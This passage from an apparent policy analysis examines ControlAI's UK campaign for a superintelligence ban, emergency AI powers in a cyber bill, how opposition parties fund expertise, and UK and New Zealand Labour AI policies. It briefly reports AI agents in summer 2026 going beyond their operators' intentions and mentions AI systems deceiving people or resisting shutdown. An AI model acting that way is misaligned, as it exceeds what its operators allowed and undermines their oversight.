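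In a debate on 2 June, Sobel argued that the powers would cover the development of superintelligence in UK data centres, and cases where there was enough evidence that things would go wrong (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026)). But under NC12, an emergency began only once an AI system had helped compromise an important network, and the system also had to be available already to many people in Britain or to essential services. That definition would not have covered a dangerous model that its developer had not yet released. Ministers also could not have stopped a model running in an American data centre.

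MPs debated NC12 on 16 June with dozens of other proposals, whose texts are in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They rejected the three other amendments they voted on, then passed the bill without voting on NC12, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

In a July debate, parliamentarians complained that the UK cyber bill had an "AI-shaped hole", according to *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026). *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by early September, peers were calling for emergency powers such as a kill switch.

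On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment, which would help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers will settle the details in later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that what appears to be the same clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

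ControlAI may have contributed, since NC12 came months earlier, but ministers had a more immediate reason to act. On 7 September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update* about several incidents that summer in which AI agents had gone beyond their operators' intentions. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had reported the incidents.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

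On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. It would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK and create powers to monitor the industry. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that such bills rarely pass without government support and that MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue.

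Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the bill's next stage, its second reading, was due on 13 November.

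Ben Lake, an MP for the Welsh party Plaid Cymru who co-sponsored NC12, has kept raising the subject. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reported on 26 October that he would call for binding rules that evening. In November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate he was to lead as the first of its kind, though MPs had discussed AI safety in Westminster Hall, their second debating chamber, in December 2025.

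On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that countries must agree to always keep humans in control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The government now shares ControlAI's general concern but has not adopted the group's main demand.

### How much the evaluation proves

lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest and cheapest in recent British politics. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose this and ask for criticism.

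Their comparison covers eight other campaigns, most of them successful ones, which makes it a fairly demanding test. But the result depends on whom one counts. ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, while some of the other campaigns counted only MPs. For MPs alone, their figures give these approximate rates:

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Months | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
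|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 47 | 16 | 3 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | 66 | 3 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 | 7 | 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 42 | 10 | 10–20 |

By this measure ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour, which had fewer staff working on Parliament. The Big Ask was quicker partly because it asked MPs only to sign a motion registering their support. The People's Pledge had a cause that most of the public already supported, whereas ControlAI was asking politicians to worry about something few of them had heard of. When it started, only one serving legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI.

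The rate also depends on the starting date. lgonza and their co-author count from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, and counting from then would lower the rate by about a fifth. She also writes that the message is spreading "faster and faster", but new signatures have slowed from about eight a month in the campaign's first year to about five a month more recently. The campaign passed 100 supporters around December 2025 and reached 125 in early May. The September letter is a better sign of progress, because more than 70 people at Westminster were willing to endorse a ban, a much bolder request than the original statement.

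The 48.5% success rate contrasts with Camp and colleagues' finding that a visiting advocate won no extra support for veterans' bills, but it may partly reflect who agreed to meet. Politicians who accept a meeting on AI are probably more worried about it than those who ignore the invitation. ControlAI says it contacted all UK lawmakers, and it held roughly 160 meetings, about one for every nine of them. Nobody has compared the people it briefed with similar people it did not. ControlAI could do this by inviting politicians in random order and checking who later asks questions about AI in Parliament.

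A lawmaker who signs the statement supports it but may not understand the issue. Signing may also carry little political risk. The statement calls on Britain to deliver "its promise" of binding regulation, which Labour itself had made, so a Labour MP who signed was partly endorsing party policy. Asking members a few questions before and after each briefing, such as what safety tests can and cannot show, would reveal whether they had learned anything.

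### The case for one-sided briefings

ControlAI (2026) argues that most lawmakers will not hear about extinction risk from AI unless somebody briefs them. It calls this an "awareness gap" and claims that when it started, virtually nobody was raising the risk directly with lawmakers. MPs' small teams have little time to read technical papers. García Martínez found that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive people or resist being shut down. She also quotes an American campaigner who met with at least five congressional offices in December 2024 that did not know existing whistleblower laws left out AI developers.

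This argument was strong in 2025, and POST's recent briefings, which do not cover loss of control, did little to weaken it. It has weakened now that ministers report to Parliament on AI agents exceeding their instructions. Even García Martínez attributes some of the campaign's growth to deepfakes and the speed of AI development.

The case against these briefings is that they leave out opposing views. García Martínez advocates banning superintelligence on the ground that it "cannot be developed safely or controllably". That is a respectable position, but some experts think the problem can be solved, and several companies are trying to solve it. A lawmaker who hears only one side may mistake a disputed forecast for an established fact. Asking lawmakers for a signature makes this worse, because politicians find it hard to abandon a position they have taken in public.

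García Martínez has sensible rules for her own conduct. She advises campaigners to give every party the same message, state how certain they are and admit when a question is outside their field. But an adviser who follows all of these rules can still leave out the best opposing argument.

AI companies mostly meet ministers, while the campaign group ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, so the two rarely have to respond to each other's arguments. The UK's register of lobbyists reveals little about either side's lobbying because it covers consultants who lobby for clients, but not staff who lobby for their own company or campaign group.

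### The all-party group on AI

The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence brings the two sides closer together. All-party groups are informal clubs of MPs and peers who share an interest. They have no official powers, and outside organisations often pay for and run their administration. The AI group began in 2017. The Big Innovation Centre, a London think tank, has acted as its secretariat, with money from corporate sponsors. Early sponsors included the accounting and consulting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

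The group has mainly held meetings in Parliament where panels of academics, company representatives and others speak on subjects such as ethics, skills, data and health care. It then publishes summaries. Parliamentarians chair the meetings and can ask one speaker to respond to another, which they cannot do in a private briefing. The group also has to declare its larger donations in a public register.

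Sponsors can affect what members learn without telling them what to think. Consulting firms earn money by helping clients adopt AI, so they have more reason to pay for a session on skills or productivity than for one on whether to ban a technology. There is no good evidence on whether the meetings changed members' views or votes. Sponsorship did not stop members from worrying about catastrophe, though. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chaired the group from its start, signed ControlAI's statement.

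An all-party group could easily invite a ControlAI adviser, a company scientist and a sceptical academic to the same session and let members question them together. Finding someone neutral to pay for it would be harder.

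## What expertise can a party out of power call on?

An opposition spokesperson who hears from both campaign groups and AI companies needs an adviser who can compare what they say. Ministers can ask their civil servants to do this, but their opposition counterparts, known in Britain as shadow ministers, cannot. *Preparing for government* (Norris, Haddon and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Institute for Government think tank, found that many members of the shadow cabinet had just one or two advisers to help them develop policy. The UK's AI Security Institute alone has more than 100 technical staff, but they work for the government of the day.

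The Institute for Government's *Preparation for government by opposition parties or leadership challengers* points out that ministers also make policy using research and data that nobody outside government can see. A party also loses knowledge of how government works during years in opposition. Collinge and Terry (2024) calculated in *Into Power 01* that only 15% of Labour's shadow ministers before the 2024 election had served in the Labour governments of 1997 to 2010.

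### Public money in the UK

Since 1975, opposition parties in the House of Commons have received public funding called Short Money, after Edward Short, the minister who introduced it. The Members Estimate Committee's *Consolidated list of provisions of the Resolutions of the House* (2026) gives the rates for 2025/26. A party received £22,853 for each seat it won at the last general election and £45.64 for every 200 votes. The leader of the largest opposition party received a further £1.06 million to run an office. At these rates the Conservatives, with 121 seats and 6.8 million votes, qualified for about £5.4 million, and the Liberal Democrats, with 72 seats and 3.5 million votes, for about £2.4 million.

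Parties may spend Short Money on research, developing alternative policies and shadowing ministers, but not on election campaigns. Most of it pays the salaries of researchers in the party's central offices, according to the Institute for Government's *Rules for funding for political parties*. A party that joins a government loses the money. When the Liberal Democrats entered a coalition in 2010, they had to cut their research staff just as they took on responsibility for government policy.

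The formula suits established parties best. A party that forms between elections gets nothing, and one that won five seats or fewer cannot receive more than about £395,000. Reform UK won five seats and 4.1 million votes in 2024, and would have qualified for more than £1 million without the cap. *Reform rakes in 5.4 million as crypto boost leaves Tories trailing* (2026), a post on the political blog Guido Fawkes, shows that Reform accepted about £5.5 million in donations in the last quarter of 2025 and no public funds. Public funds made up about 40% of what the Conservatives accepted that quarter and 36% of what the Liberal Democrats accepted.

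A separate Policy Development Grant helps parties write their manifestos. *Political Parties* (Wright, 2026), a parliamentary answer, confirmed that the total is still £2 million a year, shared among all parties with at least two sitting MPs, including the governing party. Half is split equally, and the rest depends mainly on votes. If ten parties qualify, each gets £100,000 from the equal half, roughly what it costs to employ one specialist. The total has not risen since Parliament set it in 2000, though prices have nearly doubled.

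The government has a good deal of influence over how much funding its critics receive. In 2015 the chancellor, George Osborne, proposed cutting both Short Money and the Policy Development Grant by 19%. White noted in *Short money* that the saving would be largely symbolic, since all the opposition parties together could claim less than £10 million that year. Ministers later backed down on Short Money, but a government with a majority could try again.

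### Talks with civil servants before an election

Before an election, shadow ministers can hold confidential "access talks" with the senior officials who would work for them if they won. The prime minister authorises the talks and the cabinet secretary, the most senior civil servant, oversees them. Norris and colleagues found that the talks usually begin about 16 months before the last possible date for an election, but those for the 2015 election began only seven months before it.

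Officials are not allowed to give policy advice in access talks, but they can ask questions. A former department head told Norris and colleagues that an official could set out "five pages of analysis without the final page of conclusions". Before the 2005 election, another believed a Conservative review of possible savings had major flaws. The official could not tell the party this, but asked enough questions for the shadow minister to work it out.

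A shadow minister planning to license frontier AI models could get similar help. An official might ask who would inspect the companies and how the government would recruit those inspectors, but could not reveal confidential test results or say whether licensing was a good idea. The talks also come too late to help with most of the bills a party scrutinises between elections. Some politicians withhold plans from officials, as Gordon Brown did before the 1997 election with his plan to make the Bank of England independent.

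Prime ministers have begun to allow similar talks for leadership contenders in the governing party. Civil Service World's *Starmer clears civil service access talks with Labour leadership candidates* (2026) reported in June that Andy Burnham, now prime minister, was the only confirmed candidate.

An incoming American president has more time to prepare than an incoming British prime minister. A new president takes office 70 to 80 days after the election, and federal agencies have to brief the incoming team during that period. A British opposition leader who wins usually takes over within a day.

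### Minority staff in Congress

The minority party in Congress has its own committee staff. House rules let the minority choose up to ten of the 30 professional staff that a committee can normally appoint, and it usually gets about a third of the committee's money. In the Senate, minority members can ask for at least a third of a committee's staff budget.

These aides prepare the minority's questions, draft amendments and often write its separate reports. Many have spent years on one committee, and Crosson and colleagues found that such experience matters more than the number of staff. British opposition parties have no comparable staff, because the officials who support select committees work for all the members.

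However, if a committee has 60 staff, a minority with a third of them would have only 20 people to cover everything from telecoms to health care, and probably only one or two would follow AI. When control of a chamber changes, the parties swap staff shares, so many aides on the losing side have to find other work.

### Research services that answer every party

An opposition party can check an idea with CRS or the House of Commons Library without the government finding out, but the party has to decide for itself what it wants.

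Norway's parliament, the Stortinget, reports that its research section handled 314 requests in 2025. Parties made 178 of them, and most of the rest came from other countries' parliaments. The section also helps parties with the national budget.

Requests from the Norwegian parties peaked at 363 in 2016 and have since fallen by half. The 2025 election explains part of the fall, since members ask fewer questions in an election year, but the 236 requests in 2024 were also well below the peak. The parties may have hired more advisers of their own, or members may now find simple facts for themselves. Making a service free and confidential does not guarantee that parties will use it.

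### Bodies that cost party policies

Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO) works out what any member's proposal would cost. It opened in 2012 after Julia Gillard negotiated with independent MPs to secure support for her minority government (Scone Advocate, *PBO suggests major parties release election commitments weekly*). A member can ask for a costing in confidence, change the policy and ask again. The PBO uses data from government departments, so the opposition benefits indirectly, to some extent, from the civil service. During an election campaign it publishes the costings that parties request.

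After each election, the Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO) reports on the cost of the main parties' promises. It counted a record 601 commitments in its report on the 2025 election (PBO, 2025). Because parties know the report is coming, they have a good reason to cost their policies accurately before announcing them.

The service is short of staff because it is so popular. Burns (2026), chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees it, said in *Public Accounts and Audit Joint Committee* that the average time for a costing had risen from 15 to 24 days. The committee backed the Parliamentary Budget Office's (PBO's) request for an extra A$1.9 million a year, partly to hire ten more staff. The office completed 118 costing options in the first three months of 2026, down from 191 in the previous quarter, partly because it spent January improving its models (Parliamentary Budget Office's *PBO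 Activity Report 2025-26 Quarter 3* (2026)). Unfinished requests lapse when Parliament ends, which accounted for 415 withdrawn requests in 2022 and 112 in 2025 (Parliamentary Budget Office's *PBO Activity Report 2025-26 Quarter 4* (2026)).

The Dutch government's economic forecasting agency, the CPB, has analysed election manifestos since 1986. Parties submit their plans voluntarily, and the CPB estimates the effects on public finances, jobs and household incomes. Some parties refuse, including Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom in 2021 and 2023. Critics complain that parties design policies to do well in the CPB's models.

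A costing body could easily estimate the price of a new AI regulator with 200 inspectors, but it could not put a reliable figure on a disaster they might prevent. This would be a serious problem, because a safety policy would appear as a cost with no benefit. A costing is still worth having because it forces a party to say how many inspectors it wants and what they would do.

British opposition parties have no official service to check the cost of their policies. The Office for Budget Responsibility examines only the government's plans, and in 2013 the chancellor, George Osborne, rejected Labour's request to let it check Labour's manifesto.

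### Germany's party foundations

Germany spends far more than Britain on expertise for its parties. The Bundestag gives its parliamentary groups more than €100 million a year, mostly for staff, and opposition groups receive a supplement. The federal government also gives well over €500 million a year to six foundations, each close to one party. The two largest, the Friedrich Ebert Foundation (close to the Social Democrats) and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (close to the Christian Democrats), each have a budget of roughly €200 million.

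The foundations spend much of this money on offices abroad and also fund scholarships and public education, so most of it does not go to policy advice. But they employ policy specialists whose jobs do not depend on the next election. After the Free Democrats lost all their seats in the Bundestag in 2013, the federal government kept funding the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to the party.

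The foundations share their parties' outlook but must be legally separate. In 1986 the Federal Constitutional Court approved their funding on condition that they kept their independence, and they may not campaign for a party. People still move between parties and foundations. Martin Schulz, the Social Democrats' candidate for chancellor in 2017, took over the Ebert Foundation in 2020. The Green politician Jan Philipp Albrecht, who had steered the EU's data protection law through the European Parliament, became co-head of the Heinrich Böll Foundation in 2022 after four years as a state minister. His party therefore kept access to his experience with technology law.

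Public funding raises the question of which parties should receive it. For years the foundation close to the far-right AfD received no federal money. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2023 that excluding it required a law, and the Bundestag passed one that November. To qualify, a foundation must support the democratic constitution, and its party must have won enough seats for a parliamentary group in three elections in a row. Opponents of the AfD welcomed the first condition, but it means that officials appointed by rival parties have to judge the foundation's politics.

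### Think tanks that live on donations

British and American think tanks get most of their money from companies, charitable foundations and rich individuals. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-leaning British think tank, has a budget of a few million pounds a year. The conservative Heritage Foundation in Washington raises about $100 million a year.

According to Jayanetti's *The new wonkocracy*, IPPR and another think tank, Demos, did much to shape Labour's programme before its 1997 victory. IPPR ran a Commission on Social Justice, whose secretary, David Miliband, became Tony Blair's head of policy in opposition and later in Downing Street. Geoff Mulgan, a co-founder of Demos, also joined Blair's policy staff. Nick Pearce ran IPPR, then Gordon Brown's policy unit, then IPPR again. Queen Mary University of London's *Policy making in and out of power* describes an event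 where Pearce and other party policy chiefs compared life in and out of office. Ministers spend most of their time carrying out ideas they already had, so think tanks have more chance to influence a party before it wins.

Policy Exchange played a similar role for the Conservatives before 2010. Nick Boles, one of its founders, ran a unit at party headquarters that planned how to carry out the party's main policies, with staff on loan from the big accounting firms. Michael Gove, its first chairman, became education secretary. Sam Freedman worked on education at Policy Exchange and then became Gove's adviser. Within three months of the election, Gove had secured a law that let good schools leave local authority control.

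Freedman later admitted that the Conservatives' education plans "were obviously going to cost money" and that the party had denied it. A PBO costing would have made the denial harder. Labour had a similar problem with an idea that Jayanetti traces partly to IPPR. In July 2021, IPPR recommended investing £30 billion a year in green projects, and two months later the shadow chancellor, Rachel Reeves, promised £28 billion. Labour abandoned the figure in February 2024, mainly because of worries about public borrowing.

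Charity law bars IPPR from supporting a party, so it talks to all of them. Labour Together, which is not a charity, worked openly for Labour's leaders before the 2024 election. Its research director told Jayanetti that it polled target voters before recommending any policy. That makes its advice easy for a party to use, but such a think tank would probably drop a warning about an unfamiliar danger if voters were not worried about it, while a charity is freer to give unpopular advice.

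American think tanks also serve as a reserve of future officials, because a new president fills about 4,000 posts. John Podesta founded the Center for American Progress in 2003, during George W. Bush's presidency, and helped run Barack Obama's transition in 2008. The America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials set up in 2021, supplied several members of Trump's second cabinet. German foundations play this role less because German ministers rely mainly on career civil servants.

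### When technology companies' owners pay

The Tony Blair Institute, which Blair founded after leaving office, is much larger than IPPR and works for governments around the world. Its biggest known donor is Larry Ellison, a founder of Oracle, whose foundation had given or promised about £257 million by 2025. Oracle sells databases and cloud computing to governments and supplies data-centre capacity to AI companies, so it would gain from many of the policies the institute recommends.

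Before the 2024 election, Jeegar Kakkad, one of the institute's policy directors, also worked part-time advising Labour on how technology and research could drive economic growth. The institute refused Jayanetti an interview, saying that its conversations with politicians had to stay private to protect "the free-flow of ideas". It says donors do not control its policy work.

The institute's record gives some support to that reply. Its promotion of digital identity fits Ellison's view that governments should bring their data together for AI to use, but Blair's government passed a law to introduce identity cards in 2006, long before Ellison's donations. In June 2023 the institute also called for a national laboratory to research and test AI safety, which a donor interested only in faster sales would not obviously want.

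Funders can still influence policy without giving orders, as critics said of the AI fellowships in Congress. An institute with plenty of funds for work on AI in public services will produce many detailed proposals, and a shadow minister with two advisers will tend to use what is available. A party can protect itself by publishing its advisers' other jobs and asking a critic with different funding to read important proposals. If a company or think tank lends a party staff for free, the loan counts as a donation, and the party has to report it if it is large enough.

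### Turning advice into a policy

The Institute for Government has studied why some policies made in opposition succeed, and its researcher Catherine Haddon set out five lessons in *Five lessons for making policy in opposition* (Progressive Britain, 2012). Parties should choose a few priorities, bring in outsiders, use scarce time well, make their policies fit together, and think about how to carry them out. She warns that outsiders have their own interests and may "capture" a party. They also tend to be polite to a party that looks likely to win, so its leaders hear less criticism than they should.

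Labour's preparation for the minimum wage before 1997 is one of the best examples in Norris and colleagues. The party gathered new academic evidence on whether a minimum wage would destroy jobs. It also planned a Low Pay Commission to advise on the rate, which made business groups less hostile. Working groups dealt with awkward details, such as what to do about au pairs. The new government announced the legislation two weeks after the election. An AI bill could take a similar approach, with Parliament setting the aim and an independent commission recommending which models the rules should cover.

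A party that leaves AI to one enthusiastic specialist risks repeating the Conservatives' experience with health reform. Andrew Lansley had expertise, having been the party's health spokesperson for more than six years. But he said less about his plans as the election approached, and David Cameron's office never fully understood them. Once the party was in government, the reforms went badly and met enormous resistance.

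Planning in too much detail can also cause trouble. Iain Duncan Smith came into office with elaborate plans for Universal Credit, a single benefit to replace several others, and stuck to them although the timetable was unrealistic and the computer systems needed more attention. Before 2015, Labour was overly cautious and reviewed every department, sometimes in 100-page slide decks that repeated what civil servants would tell new ministers anyway. The review did find that Labour could not build the 200,000 homes a year it had promised without training more plumbers and electricians. A party planning an AI bill could similarly ask where a regulator would find enough people who can test models.

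### What the price of two AI specialists would buy

For example, if the Liberal Democrats, a mid-sized opposition party, divided their £2.4 million of Short Money equally among 25 policy areas, each would get about £98,000.

A specialist on £85,000 would cost the party about £105,500 a year, including national insurance and a 10% pension contribution. Two would cost £211,000, or about 9% of its Short Money. The salary is in line with the pay of middle-ranking ministerial advisers, but the AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 and companies pay far more, so the party would have to find people who wanted the work for reasons other than pay.

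The table shows what the party could buy with the same money if a researcher earns £45,000, an outside expert charges £600 a day and a commissioned report costs £40,000.

| Option | What £211,000 buys in a year | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Two | Can judge technical claims and answer within hours | Each knows only part of the field |
| Researchers | Three, with about £45,000 left over | Can make full use of free services such as the Commons Library and POST | Cannot check a company's safety tests |
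| Outside experts | About 350 days | Covers many subjects | Nobody on hand when a vote comes up |
| Commissioned reports | Five | Gives the party detailed plans to publish | Date quickly |
| A mixture | One specialist, one researcher and about 80 days of outside experts | Quick answers and a range of views | Depends heavily on one person |

The mixture is probably the best choice. The Library and POST already summarise published research for free, so the party would gain little by paying for more summaries. It has a greater need for someone who can say, on the day of a debate, whether a minister's claim about a model is true. The researcher should also know Parliament well, since the fellows in Congress who lacked political experience sometimes made extra work for their colleagues.

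The 80 paid days would cover eight outsiders for ten days each. They might include a lawyer who drafts bills, someone who has tested frontier models, and an engineer who thinks the party worries too much. The party could ask them to find the faults in its draft policy before ministers do.

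## What AI policies have parties written in opposition, and what became of them?

An opposition party's AI policy can be anything from one sentence in a manifesto to a bill with definitions and penalties. The Labour parties of the UK and New Zealand and the Democrats in the United States have all written AI policy out of power since 2023. Four questions help to judge the results:

- Does the party identify a specific failure in current policy, such as a bad law or a missing power?
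- Does it name a body to fix the failure, with legal powers and a budget?
- Does it deal with the risks of frontier AI?
- Does it cite evidence that other people can check?

A party with a vague AI policy may lack the expertise to write a detailed one. It may also have decided that vagueness is safer, because opponents can attack a budget and companies can campaign against a new regulator. More advisers would help only with the lack of expertise.

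### UK Labour's promise of binding rules

In June 2023 Lucy Powell, then UK Labour's shadow digital secretary, suggested that companies should need a licence to build advanced AI, as they do for medicines and nuclear power. She complained that nobody regulated the large language models that other firms were building into their own products.

Peter Kyle took over the technology brief that September and proposed a narrower policy. In February 2024 he told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that Labour would replace the voluntary agreements on AI testing with a statutory code. Developers would have to tell the government when they planned to build systems above a certain capability, test them under independent oversight and share the results. The results would help the government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, check what companies were doing. Kyle gave no budget, but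 he identified a real gap, which the Commons technology committee confirmed three months later, and named a body that could help fill it.

Labour's June 2024 manifesto was vague about AI safety and said far more about growth. It promised an industrial strategy that supported AI, easier planning permission for data centres and a National Data Library. It described regulators as ill-equipped for new technologies, but its remedy was a Regulatory Innovation Office to speed up approvals. Its only promise on frontier AI was "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", in a sentence that also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes.

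Labour still had the expertise in June that it had in February, but it was about 20 points ahead in the polls and courting business, so it had little to gain from telling voters how it would regulate some of the world's richest companies. This is good evidence that the party left detail out of its manifesto on purpose, though manifestos are always shorter than the policies behind them.

### What UK Labour did in office

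In its first legislative programme, in July 2024, the new government promised to seek "appropriate legislation" on the most powerful models but did not include a bill. That November Kyle, by then the technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year.

In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan instead of the law that Labour had promised. Its author, Matt Clifford, was a technology investor who had helped the previous, Conservative government organise the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. He made 50 recommendations, including special zones for data centres and a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030, and the government said it would take all of them forward. Clifford supported the safety institute's work, but his plan was for growth. Political Quarterly criticised the government's "techno-solutionism" for neglecting practical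 problems with infrastructure, data and the spread of AI through the economy.

Ministers put off the bill during 2025, reportedly in part to stay close to the Trump administration. They kept the other promise in that manifesto sentence when Parliament made it a crime that year to create sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent. That law had few opponents and did not threaten Britain's access to new AI models or its relations with Washington.

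The security incidents of summer 2026 revived the argument. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover. Days later, the AI minister promised stronger safeguards against advanced AI, according to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026).

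In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the most thorough account of what was missing, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps. These include the lack of a statutory right for the government to access models, of any requirement for companies' safety claims to be independently verified, and of any duty on companies to report incidents. Ministers have no power to stop dangerous development, and whistleblowers lack protection. Labour MPs hold seven of the committee's 11 seats, including the chair. Kyle's 2024 plan would have begun to fill at least two of the gaps.

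On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, on the same BBC programme where Kyle had proposed one almost three years earlier. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that companies in the United States and China develop most frontier AI, so a British law could achieve little and might make Britain lose access to new models. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling such a law "not something any one country could pass".

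Reynolds has a point about access. In 2024 Meta and Apple held back some AI products from the European Union and blamed its regulations, though mainly those on data protection and competition. But one country can pass a law on frontier AI. South Korea's took effect in January 2026 and puts safety duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, though it does not require independent tests before release. Having no such law did not guarantee Britain access, since American export controls cut off its access for a time in 2026.

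The government's position is also less consistent than Reynolds made it sound. According to Smith, its October amendment to the cyber security bill would let ministers inspect AI companies and test their platforms. Ministers could choose to test a model, but companies would have no standing duty to submit one.

UK Labour is the best available test of whether expertise or incentives matter more, because the same party went from having a few advisers to having the whole civil service. In office it could consult the AI Security Institute's specialists, yet it still retreated from its promise. Ministers may have changed their minds because of something they learned in government, such as how easily a company can avoid a small market, but Labour already knew that most of these companies were American when it made the promise in 2024.

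### New Zealand Labour's action plan

In early August 2026, three months before New Zealand's general election, only the Greens had published any AI policy for it, according to The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where’s all the AI policy?* (2026). They wanted a one-year halt to new permits for data centres. Labour, the largest opposition party, published its *AI in New Zealand’s Interests Action Plan* (2026) on 9 September.

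No author's name appears on Labour's plan, though the authorisation line identifies Rob Salmond, a party official, as responsible for publishing it. Labour's leader, Chris Hipkins, and its technology spokesperson, Reuben Davidson, launched it at a university technology hub in Wellington. The plan shows signs of haste, with two sentences about AI in public services repeated word for word in the section on schools.

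Labour drew heavily on an Australian framework, according to *Labour unveils AI Action Plan* (2026), a summary by the law firm MinterEllison. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had announced that framework on 15 July, including an Office of AI, protection for creative work and enforceable standards for data centres. Hipkins made "no apology" for the similarities, interest.co.nz reported in *Labour eyes tight energy rules for data centres*. He argued that a common approach would help businesses that work in both countries and give New Zealand more influence over technology companies.

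Borrowing from another country is a sensible strategy for a party with few advisers because that country's civil service has already done the work, but the party also inherits the other country's omissions. Andrew Lensen, who researches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, had recommended borrowing a month earlier, telling The Spinoff that New Zealand could "copy their homework".

Labour promised four main things:

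- An Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate policy, write standards for responsible use, set expectations for government purchasing and identify emerging risks.
- An online safety regulator would have a wider remit than the one the government already planned for its ban on social media for under-16s. Labour might later make it independent of the Department of Internal Affairs.
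- A copyright framework would let creators control how AI companies use their work and get paid for it.
- Data centres would have to secure their own renewable energy, pay for their own grid connections, cut demand when the grid is under stress and use water efficiently.

Labour also promised to expand an expert advisory panel to include lawyers, unions, artists, small businesses and Māori representatives, and to have it report directly to ministers.

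The plan is strongest where it addresses specific failures. Labour objected to a law change letting the Ministry of Social Development make automated decisions, and promised that a person would stay accountable for any decision about access to services. It also warned that government agencies could come to depend on a few foreign suppliers whose fees might rise. Its promise to ban non-consensual deepfake pornography added less, since a parliamentary committee was already considering such a bill.

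The proposed institutions are weaker. Labour wanted to create the Office of AI "from existing resources", and Hipkins suggested moving the government's digital delivery agency into the prime minister's department. That would supply staff, though people who build online services may know little about testing AI models. The office would set standards and expectations, but Labour gave it no power to demand information or fine anyone. RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) reported that Davidson could not put a cost on the policy when an interviewer asked. He defended it as an action plan.

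Labour cited no sources in the plan, even where evidence was easy to find. It warned that data centres could raise household power bills but gave no figures, though The Spinoff had reported in August that data centres used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025.

The plan does not cover frontier AI, loss of control or AI-assisted weapons. The risks Davidson listed in the Labour press release were job losses, harmful content, energy costs and a lack of accountability. Labour also wrote that New Zealand could not "press pause on AI" and should not try. The party already knew of the idea that AI could threaten humanity. At a debate before the 2023 election, Hipkins answered "potentially" when asked whether it did, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Why ignoring the threat of AI puts everyone at risk* (2023).

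New Zealand has no frontier developers, so Labour could reasonably leave out rules for them. But hackers and fraudsters can use foreign models against New Zealanders, and a government can prepare for that without regulating developers. Labour could have had its new office assess such threats, or promised to work with Britain's testers. Albanese's framework covered defence as well as jobs and copyright, according to the Science Media Centre's *Should NZ copy Australia's 'Office of AI'?*, but Labour's plan left defence out.

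### What the election did to the plan

Labour won the most party votes in the November election, 29.9% against 28.4% for the governing National Party, but National took 40 seats to Labour's 36 because it won more constituencies. *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* (MacManus, 2026) reports that the three governing parties have 65 of the 130 seats, and Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori have 58. The centrist Opportunity Party holds the other seven, which would not be enough to give Labour's side a majority.

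The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, therefore opened talks with Opportunity, although he had promised during the campaign not to work with it. In *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, Oliver (2026) thought a new government was unlikely before the new year. Labour almost certainly has no minister to carry out its plan.

Parts of the plan could survive without Labour because other parties already wanted something similar. National had promised during the campaign to require new data centres to bring new, reliable power generation. The government's bill would create the online safety regulator, so Labour can propose amendments to widen the regulator's remit. The Office of AI and the copyright framework have less support. David Seymour, the leader of ACT, another governing party, said government departments already had guidance on AI and an online safety regulator already existed.

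### Democrats in Congress

Democrats lost the White House in January 2025 and began the new Congress in the minority in both chambers, but they had experience with AI policy. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and many of the people who wrote and carried it out were still in Washington. President Trump revoked the order on his first day.

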